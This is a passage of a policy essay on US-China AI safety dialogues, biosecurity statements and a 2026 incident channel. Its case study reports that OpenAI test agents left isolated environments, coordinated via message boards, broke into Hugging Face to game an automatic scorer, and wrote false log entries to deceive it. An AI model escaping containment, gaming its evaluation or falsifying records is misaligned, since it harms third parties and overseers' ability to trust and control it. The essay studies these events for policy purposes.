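Yassif and Dai signed the text that came out of the meeting, NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). It makes seven requests of the "international community":

1. treat the misuse of biology by non-state actors as a shared priority;
2. assess emerging biological risks together, including those that involve AI;
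3. invest in technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology;
4. pursue mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and of the customers who place them;
5. support experts in writing joint standards for overseeing research that could be used for harm;
6. develop frameworks to guard against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life;
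7. keep training young biosecurity specialists.

The fourth request is the most concrete, and outsiders could check fairly easily whether a government had met it. None of the seven asks anyone to report an AI failure. The second comes closest, because a joint assessment needs evidence, but the statement does not specify who would supply it.

Like the London declaration, the statement names non-state actors as the danger. Both countries also have an unusually strong reason to warn each other about biological threats, since an epidemic that starts in one could easily reach the other. But the statement does nothing to make it easier for a company to admit that its safeguard failed.

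### The INHR–CNAS recommendations

A second dialogue came closer to proposing a channel for warnings. INHR, a civil society organisation with a branch in Geneva, runs it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people from 13 countries, including China, Russia and India, mainly discuss the safety of military AI. This may be the dialogue that DefenseScoop described without naming the organisers, because that one also met in Thailand in 2024.

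In May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biology, which produced INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Fourteen organisations endorsed the 20 recommendations, among them Concordia AI, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CNAS staff helped draft them, but CNAS has a policy of not endorsing such documents.

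Three of the recommendations are relevant to warnings. Each government should name an agency as the technical contact for its own security, health and AI institutions, and should also designate a contact for other governments. Doing so would answer Gillian Hadfield's question after Venice about whom to call. The last recommendation is to "institutionalize international information sharing" about biological threats that involve AI, in support of counter-terrorism and international security. It does not define a threat, so a government could reasonably report a terrorist group that was using AI to look for a pathogen but not report a domestic company whose model would have helped the group.

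Another recommendation is that testers should not confirm a suspected danger in a laboratory if doing so might create something dangerous. They should use safe substitute experiments instead. This is plainly right, but it means the evidence behind a biological warning will often be indirect and easier for a suspicious recipient to dismiss.

INHR launched the recommendations on 12 December 2025 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) advertises a 45-minute session with Chinese, American and Indian speakers. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, lists the same day as the last of a five-day session on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. The diplomats at that session failed to finish their report and had to schedule three more weeks of talks for 2026, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*. INHR had also suggested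 a way to give the convention's members scientific advice on AI. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that in August 2026 experts were still discussing how to design an advisory mechanism. The launch took place in the same building and week as the talks, but there is no public sign that the recommendations changed them.

### Two ways for a meeting to do harm

The INHR recommendations do not cover what a government should leave out when it shares information. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) ask which subjects American and Chinese participants can discuss without leaking anything sensitive, and they name two dangers.

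The first is proliferation, by which they mean spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and military uses). Sharing safety knowledge can also spread these capabilities. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it easier to steer away from harm but also more useful for everything else. A rival who learns to do this better gets both benefits.

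The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which people reveal how advanced a country's or developer's AI is even though their government wanted to keep that secret. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or accidentally while discussing something else. The rival could then prepare countermeasures or attack a weakness it had learned about. It might also become bolder because it no longer had to allow for unknown abilities.

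Participants can reveal capabilities without giving technical details. Guest and Williams point out that if the Americans keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have improved at biology. News that a company has started testing for a danger, or has suddenly tightened its precautions, can give the same impression.

The brief recommends subjects that people can discuss using public sources, such as lessons from regulation, red lines and published safety research. It also separates tests of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from tests of a model's ability to evade human oversight. Testers often have to coax a model into showing what it can do, and a rival could reuse their methods to get help with an attack. It is harder to see how a rival could turn a model's ability to evade its own operators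 into a weapon. By this reasoning, the scientists who discussed deception in Shanghai chose a safer subject than biology.

Guest and Williams concede that discussions might be more productive if participants could describe safety problems in unreleased systems, but think it would be hard to do so without revealing something about those systems. They deliberately don't address how much secrecy is worth giving up to have fewer accidents, a question that anyone deciding whether to send a warning has to answer.

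*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests a partial solution. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum. They think rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols than on testing models, partly because tests for biological and other mass-casualty weapons involve security secrets. The protocols they discuss include standards for incident reports, which they say would have to specify which incidents to report and what information to share with whom. Two governments could therefore agree on the form of a biological warning in advance.

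### The evaluators' working group

By August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI had brought together people who were much more likely to know of a failure. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a standing group of people from organisations that test the biological capabilities of AI systems in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The conveners do not publish the membership, and the Chatham House rule applies.

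Under the group's rules, participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, so an evaluator who has found an undisclosed safeguard failure cannot mention it. Participants must not share exact prompts, ways round safeguards or the weaknesses of particular models, even with the names removed.

The group probably could not exist without these rules, since few companies or governments would let their evaluators attend otherwise. It can still make a later warning easier to understand. Testers do not always report even how much reasoning effort a model used, which can change its score. NTI says the group will publish voluntary reporting conventions, and its planned products include a shared template.

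The group also distinguishes three kinds of study that are easy to confuse. Capability evaluations measure how well a model does certain tasks, safeguard evaluations test whether the controls around it work, and "uplift" studies compare what people achieve with and without AI. A failed safeguard does not prove that the model could have helped anyone do harm, but an official who hears only that a "biological safeguard failed" may assume that it does.

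### What a laboratory could tell

A hypothetical developer in Hangzhou finds, three weeks after releasing a model, that some users can get answers to biology questions the model should refuse. Its engineers repair the safeguard in a few days, but several American companies use similar protection. One of the engineers is about to meet American colleagues and has permission to warn them, as long as she does not help anyone repeat the failure.

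She could say what kind of safeguard failed. A developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen users' questions or restrict who has access. If she said that the screening had failed, the Americans would know which safeguard to check, but nobody would learn how to get past it. She would have to be vaguer if only one or two companies used that kind of screening, because an attacker who heard about it would know whom to target.

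She would find it harder to say how serious the failure was. She could say how long it lasted and whether anyone outside the company had exploited it, but the Americans would also want to know whether the answers were good enough to help someone cause harm. If she said yes, they would not learn how to get such answers, so there would be little risk of proliferation. But they would learn that a Chinese model had reached that level, which Beijing might well consider a secret. She could say instead that the company had taken the failure seriously enough to suspend access, but the Americans might infer the model's capability from that too.

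She could also tell them that a fix exists and describe it in general terms, such as a second check on the model's answers. The exact details might reveal the vulnerability, though that matters less once every copy of the model has the fix. If the model is open-weight, as many Chinese models are, the details might have to stay secret as long as anyone uses a copy without the fix.

She should not repeat the users' questions, how they got around the screening, the model's answers or the test material that exposed the problem. Sharing these details with a trusted colleague over dinner would be no safer, because the colleague could pass them on.

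### Whether a stripped warning still helps

A warning helps a capable developer if it gives the engineers a reason to test something they would otherwise not have tested. "A biological safeguard failed" is almost useless, because any serious developer already expects some safeguards to fail. "Our screening failed, and our routine tests missed it for three weeks" is much more useful, because American engineers who rely on similar tests could devise new ones the same day. They would not need the design, just as the Soviet engineers who could read about American coded locks did not.

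A small company with no biologists would learn less from the same sentence. It might not be able to find the fault from a hint, so it would need the fix itself or direct help from someone who understood the problem.

Officials have a different problem, because they could not check the engineer's account without the details she left out. The Soviet explosion report of 1960 had the same problem. Officials could still act on the seriousness of the failure, for instance by asking suppliers of synthetic DNA to look more closely at unusual orders.

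Researchers at Microsoft had to solve a similar problem with a real discovery. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could help designs for dangerous proteins evade the software that screens DNA orders. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA synthesis companies around the world received a fix and that the journal *Science* published a paper on the finding in October 2025. *Science* had rejected the first version because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

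The authors and the journal then agreed to withhold some of the data and software from the public. Researchers can apply to see them, and a Swiss-based nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who has a legitimate reason, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* explains. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running permanently. The public can still read about the danger, and the companies have the fix.

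The Hangzhou engineer's company could similarly give the details to an intermediary that both countries trusted. The intermediary would confirm to the Americans that the failure was real and serious without telling them how it happened. IBBIS might be a candidate, since it endorsed the INHR recommendations alongside several Chinese organisations.

The Hangzhou company would have more to lose than Microsoft did, because it would be giving a foreign organisation evidence of its own mistake and of what its model can do. Horvitz and Wittmann had found a weakness in screening tools that many companies relied on. The Hangzhou company might also need permission from Beijing first. The two sides would have to choose the intermediary and agree its rules before anything went wrong, because negotiating them during an emergency could take longer than repairing the safeguard.

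## The government talks of 2024 and the incident channel of 2026

If the two governments passed on warnings about failed safeguards themselves, a Chinese engineer who wanted to warn American companies would depend less on foreign colleagues or an intermediary. Biden and Xi discussed the idea of an emergency line for AI when they met in Woodside in 2023, and Trump and Xi announced one in September 2026. In between, the two governments held one round of AI talks, which went badly.

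### Geneva, May 2024

At Woodside, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to follow up.

The White House said publicly that its envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing said its representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure". Both remarks appear in Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. Neither remark mentions a particular model or test.

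Four people who attended the talks gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. The newspaper does not identify them, but their account seems to come from the American side.

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the talks "shambolic" when he interviewed Edelman for the Brookings podcast. He blames poor diplomatic groundwork, which let the two delegations arrive with different expectations of the agenda and outcome.

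Better preparation would have spared both sides some embarrassment but might not have produced much more. The Chinese officials thought export controls were urgent, but not runaway AI, and a shared agenda would not have changed their minds. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The negotiators of 2026 seem to have avoided this problem by leaving chip controls out of the talks.

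### The revival

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, particularly after the two countries' nuclear statement of November 2024, but that the team did not seem very interested. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May. Just before the trip, a senior American official said the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

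Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI again, but did not formalise the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Hass thought the announcement would still pressure officials, because the two presidents knew they would meet again in September and would want to show some progress.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. He had earlier mentioned two of the risks under discussion, uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according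 to the Arabic news site Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

The New York meeting was mainly about trade. Lawder and Slodkowski (2026) report in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* that it also covered possible tariff cuts. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within "consultations on economic and trade issues". By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

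It accepted within the week. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nevertheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The governments published only a few sentences about what they had agreed, in their summaries of the visit.

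### The American and Chinese descriptions

Both summaries describe a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another round in the autumn, and a separate channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) puts the next round "in November", while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said "by November".

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the presidents had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is probably a matter of taste, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's usual term for AI. But the White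 House also applied the term to the "emerging technologies" that the arrangement covers, which it did not define. If a cheap agent with limited abilities wiped a hospital's records, an American official who preferred to say nothing could argue that the agent was not super-intelligent.

The Chinese word for "incident" has improved since the 2023 IDAIS statement at Ditchley, whose Chinese version used 事故, "accidents". In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin essay on what the dialogue should discuss next, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the broader word 事件, "incidents", for the channel. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* uses the narrower 重大突發事件, "major emergencies". The White House said the channel should help de-escalate serious incidents, according to the Greek magazine InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). That wording is closer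 to UDN's.

American officials have also been more specific about the agenda. Bessent wants the dialogue to cover tests of advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but EconoTimes found neither topic in the Chinese summary. Chinese officials have emphasized the United Nations more. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This disagreement need not affect an emergency line between the two capitals, but it could easily use up the time in a dialogue.

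### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to a fuller account in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

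Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions" and at another as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Letting an AI system choose targets for a small raid would violate only the first version. Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement.

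The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have included the AI dialogue. UDN reported shortly afterwards that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. No other outlet appears to have given that date. On 24 November Abiri still described the session as due that month.

The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, says that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear in early December, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at APEC. There seems to be no public report that the session of 27 November took place, or that either government has ever used the channel. The lack of reports is weak evidence that neither government has used the channel, because officials might keep a first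 message secret. It is stronger evidence that the November session did not take place, because both governments publicised the September round and would probably have publicised another.

### What a working channel needs

An official on duty must be able to decide quickly whether an event is serious enough to report. That requires an agreed threshold, but the experts who have suggested one disagree. Paul Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an agent, a much lower threshold than Kyle Chan's, which is serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, whom VOA also interviewed, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks anything that affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

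In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Triolo's threshold seems better for preventing a crisis, because a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its health system will suspect an attack before it knows whether the agent has done any damage. But it would produce many more messages, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

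The channel also needs named contacts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Triolo thinks each country would need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institute or in a new regulator. At present the publicly known contacts are Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue. They can reach their presidents, but a finance minister is an odd choice of contact for urgent technical questions, such as those about server logs.

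A standard message would save time too. It would describe what the system did and whether anyone can stop it. It could also list the networks the system reached and include a detail the recipient can check and a number to call. It should probably omit how the system escaped, since Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

None of this helps if the government has not heard about the incident. Suppose an agent built by a Shanghai company gets into an American hospital's network on a Friday night, and an engineer notices on Saturday. Unless the law requires the company to tell a ministry at once, its managers may spend the weekend deciding whether to tell anyone. Triolo therefore thinks domestic reporting rules have to come before the threshold. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, also wants mandatory incident reporting,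 and cites civil aviation as an industry that keeps innovating under strict safety rules. He wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report.

By early December 2026, the public record contained an agreement to build a channel and the names of two senior politicians. Neither government had announced a threshold, an agency to run the channel, a message format or a requirement that companies supply it with information. They may have settled some of this privately, as governments often do with crisis lines, but a requirement on companies would be hard to keep secret because the companies would have to know about it. It also looks politically difficult in Washington, since Trump said around the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits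 Times that a notification mechanism was easily achievable but that he doubted the two countries would use it effectively. The newspaper described the private sector's absence as another weakness.

### Why the line may stay silent

In 2023, China did not answer an American call seeking an explanation for the Chinese balloon. US officials also could not get through to their Chinese counterparts in 1999, when they wanted to explain that American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. An AI channel would have to work both for explaining an accident and for asking the other side for an explanation.

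The balloon call seems to have failed because nobody in Beijing wanted to take it, so better equipment would not have helped. A warning about AI might be more likely to get an answer, because the recipient would have more to lose by ignoring it. Chinese officers lost little by refusing to discuss a balloon, but an official who ignores a message about an AI agent in a Chinese hospital's network puts Chinese patients at risk. The sender may still be reluctant to call.

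Either government could also suspend the channel over an unrelated dispute, as China did with the military talks in 2022. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a fight over tariffs or chips could stop it. The dialogue does not cover chips, but they remain just as important to Beijing. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

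Military contacts suggest how a channel might survive such quarrels. Officers from the two countries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They reviewed how each side had followed written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed an agenda for 2027. These talks also depend on political relations, but the officers have rules to review and a meeting to prepare for, while the AI channel has no published rules or calendar.

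The hardest obstacle may be the American accusation that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their own systems on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

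If the accusation is true, warnings are both more useful and harder to send. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up some of its faults, so a Chinese company that finds a dangerous behavior in its model might have found one that an American model shares, which the American company would want to know. But a report that the two models fail in the same odd way would look like evidence of copying, and the Chinese company's lawyers would probably advise against sending it. A false accusation could also discourage such reports, because the company would expect American officials to search anything it sent for proof.

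Bessent added to the difficulty after the Shenzhen meeting by saying that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that an American lead was the best defence. A Chinese official might reasonably expect him to quote any admission of failure in a later interview.

Beijing nevertheless agreed to the channel less than three weeks after the copying accusation. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

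Analysts disagree about how much trust the channel requires. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told The Straits Times that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun told the same newspaper that both sides need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. I think Sun is right about warnings of an attack in progress, because a hospital in Wuhan can check its own network for the agent Washington has described. Chen is right about reports of a failure in a private test, which the recipient cannot check.

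### What this leaves for unofficial dialogues

Even if the channel worked perfectly, it would not cover most failures that developers find in private tests. Under either Triolo's threshold or Chan's, an official who heard of a model that hides its abilities from testers would not have to report it. Abiri points out that notification begins after something has gone wrong, and he wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

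Unofficial groups can also draft the definitions and reporting thresholds that the channel lacks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already compared definitions of "loss of control", and they could apply several thresholds to past incidents to see which incidents each side would have reported. Serving officials may not want to do this in a formal meeting, where they might have to admit that a particular American or Chinese incident should have been reported.

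Unofficial groups have a less certain role in sharing test methods. If the official dialogue exchanges testing practices, as Bessent expects, government evaluators could take over some of the unofficial groups' work. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The biosecurity evaluators' group already does roughly this. Until the official dialogue meets regularly, the unofficial groups are the safer place to share test methods.

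The dialogues might also help officials avoid arriving at talks with different agendas, as the two governments did in Geneva in May 2024, by finding out beforehand what each side intends to raise. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met in Munich three months before Geneva, and the mismatch still occurred. Either nobody in the dialogue had learned what the Chinese officials would say, or the information did not reach the American officials, or they did not act on it.

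Unofficial participants should not replace the emergency line. A professor who hears that an AI agent is loose in a foreign network cannot order anyone to disconnect it, and a second, unofficial account could confuse the officials who can. But if the official call goes unanswered, a former diplomat could help by calling a friend in the right ministry to say that the message is genuine and someone should answer it.

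## A test: the agent attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing AI models. Neither government had anything to explain to the other, since no Chinese company carried out the attack or was a victim of it. But Chinese developers build agents too and could have used the lessons, and the next victim might be in China. The case is unusually well documented, so it is possible to work out who knew what on which day, and whether an unofficial dialogue could have passed the information on sooner.

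### From the break-in to the reports

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release, could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the agents in closed environments that were supposed to be separate. Many agents were mistakenly given impossible tasks. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

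The agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company's security staff stopped them, called in outside specialists, informed the police and published a notice on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model it used. OpenAI did not know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

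On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems. The activity had no visible connection with Hugging Face at first. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

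Details of the attack took longer to emerge. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted on 24 July that the two companies had offered little beyond their first posts, and that a few cynics thought OpenAI was using a scare story to advertise the power of its technology. OpenAI posted updates in late July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

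| What there was to tell | When it became public | Who knew earlier | Could they have told a dialogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent system had attacked Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face, its specialists and the police, for three days at most | Hugging Face could, but it soon told everyone |
| The models were OpenAI's | 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, for about a day | There was almost no time |
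| Why the agents did it | Partly on 21 July, more fully on 26 August | OpenAI, its advisers and three outside investigators, for days or weeks | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| How to prevent a repeat | In stages, from 16 July to 26 August | The two companies and the maker of the flawed software | General precautions, yes; unrepaired flaws, no |
| The full logs | Still unpublished | OpenAI; the investigators saw a large sample | No |

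The people in the third column rarely seem to attend these dialogues. None of the first four IDAIS statements includes a signatory from OpenAI, and the published list of the Tsinghua team includes nobody from an AI company. The most likely exception is Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who may have heard something early if OpenAI briefed the forum in confidence.

### The week when nobody could have said

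The World AI Conference in Shanghai ran from 17 to 20 July and had 432 foreign guest speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). It would have been an excellent place to pass on news of the attack if OpenAI had known earlier, but the company only linked its agents to the attack on the last day. If a Chinese scientist had asked an OpenAI employee about it on 18 July, the employee could honestly have answered that, as far as they knew, the company's agents were not responsible.

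That answer could have done harm if the victim had been a Chinese platform. Its engineers might have found the name of an OpenAI server in their logs several days before OpenAI found anything. A well-meaning former official in Washington would have called the company, received a sincere denial and passed it on to Beijing. A few days later, OpenAI would have admitted that the agents were its own. Chinese officials would have had good reason to distrust both the company and the former official.

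Two security teams settled the matter on 20 July by comparing what they had found. Each could check the other's evidence against its own. The "threat indicators" that the IDAIS scientists wanted companies to share are evidence of this kind. A Track II participant could help by finding the right engineer at the other company, and would not need to understand the evidence or vouch for anybody's account of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face already had a business relationship and managed without such help, but an American developer and a Chinese platform might need it.

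### The warning in May

The public waited much longer to hear about the events that led up to the attack. OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another during training in mid-May. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June another alert led OpenAI's responders to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a piece of shared internal software. It took the software offline, made some repairs, and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

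The public first heard about the message boards in the Black Hat talk on 5 August, about ten weeks after the internal team had noticed one. A meeting in June could therefore have carried a short, useful warning that agents supposed to be isolated had begun leaving each other messages in shared software. Any competent laboratory could have checked its own systems the same week. The warning would not have explained how to break into anything, so it would have been about as safe to share as the American speech on coded locks for nuclear weapons.

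But hardly anyone would have thought it worth passing on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the importance of the messages even in early July. An engineer with permission to speak freely might have considered them a curiosity and left them out of a formal report. This is one of the better arguments for regular, informal meetings between technical people. They tend to tell each other about odd things that happened at work, and someone who has seen the same thing elsewhere may realise it matters.

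### An explanation that changed

In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into giving them a pass. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions.

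The difference in motive matters because the two accounts suggest different precautions. A laboratory in Shanghai that had heard only the first would probably restrict access to its answer keys. One that had heard the second would also look for impossible tasks in its tests and check whether its agents could tamper with the records that the scorer reads.

Early reports that the agents had falsified logs to hide the break-in also need some qualification. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, reports deliberate false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts the team examined. All the false entries the team saw were easily spotted trials, and the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. This behavior is still bad, but it does not amount to a conspiracy against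 OpenAI's staff.

A dialogue participant who had faithfully passed on the July version would therefore have given a ministry an incomplete account. A later published report can publicly correct an earlier one, but someone who passes on a story privately has to remember who heard it and go back to them.

The investigation may be a better model for sharing sensitive information than a private tip. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say publicly whether anything important was missing. They wrote that nothing was, except where they noted it. A Chinese company might use a similar intermediary to confirm a failure without revealing how it happened.

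The investigation worked because OpenAI invited the investigators in, but they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its repairs or the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI says, for example, that its models can become over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with the ordinary ChatGPT controls. Other developers would very much like to know whether that is true, but their only source is OpenAI itself.

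The investigators are also American, and it is hard to imagine OpenAI giving a Chinese scientist a desk and a thousand transcripts. More modestly, a dialogue could invite people like Wijk or Greenblatt and let Chinese evaluators question them about how they reached their conclusions. The guests could answer many of the questions from their published work.

A responsible participant would not hand over the full logs, even with permission, because they contain stolen credentials and working methods of attack. OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution, since 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve all materials related to the attack, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026).

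### What China learned, and from whom

OpenAI and the outside investigators also published their reports in Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. By 29 August the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology had run a sober account based largely on the two reports. In a separate article it interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry, who recommended monitoring everything an agent does, isolating it automatically when it misbehaves, and treating every agent as a potential insider threat. The published reports thus gave people close to two Chinese ministries a detailed account of an American failure, apparently without help from any dialogue.

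Some Chinese readers had drawn lessons earlier. In July, Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence. He said a human hacker gives up after a few hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and then succeed. He also asked people who disclose AI incidents to separate confirmed facts from speculation, because AI can now write a technical analysis that looks expert but is wrong.

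Chinese state media were more interested in which model Hugging Face used to analyse the attack. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the material. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself.

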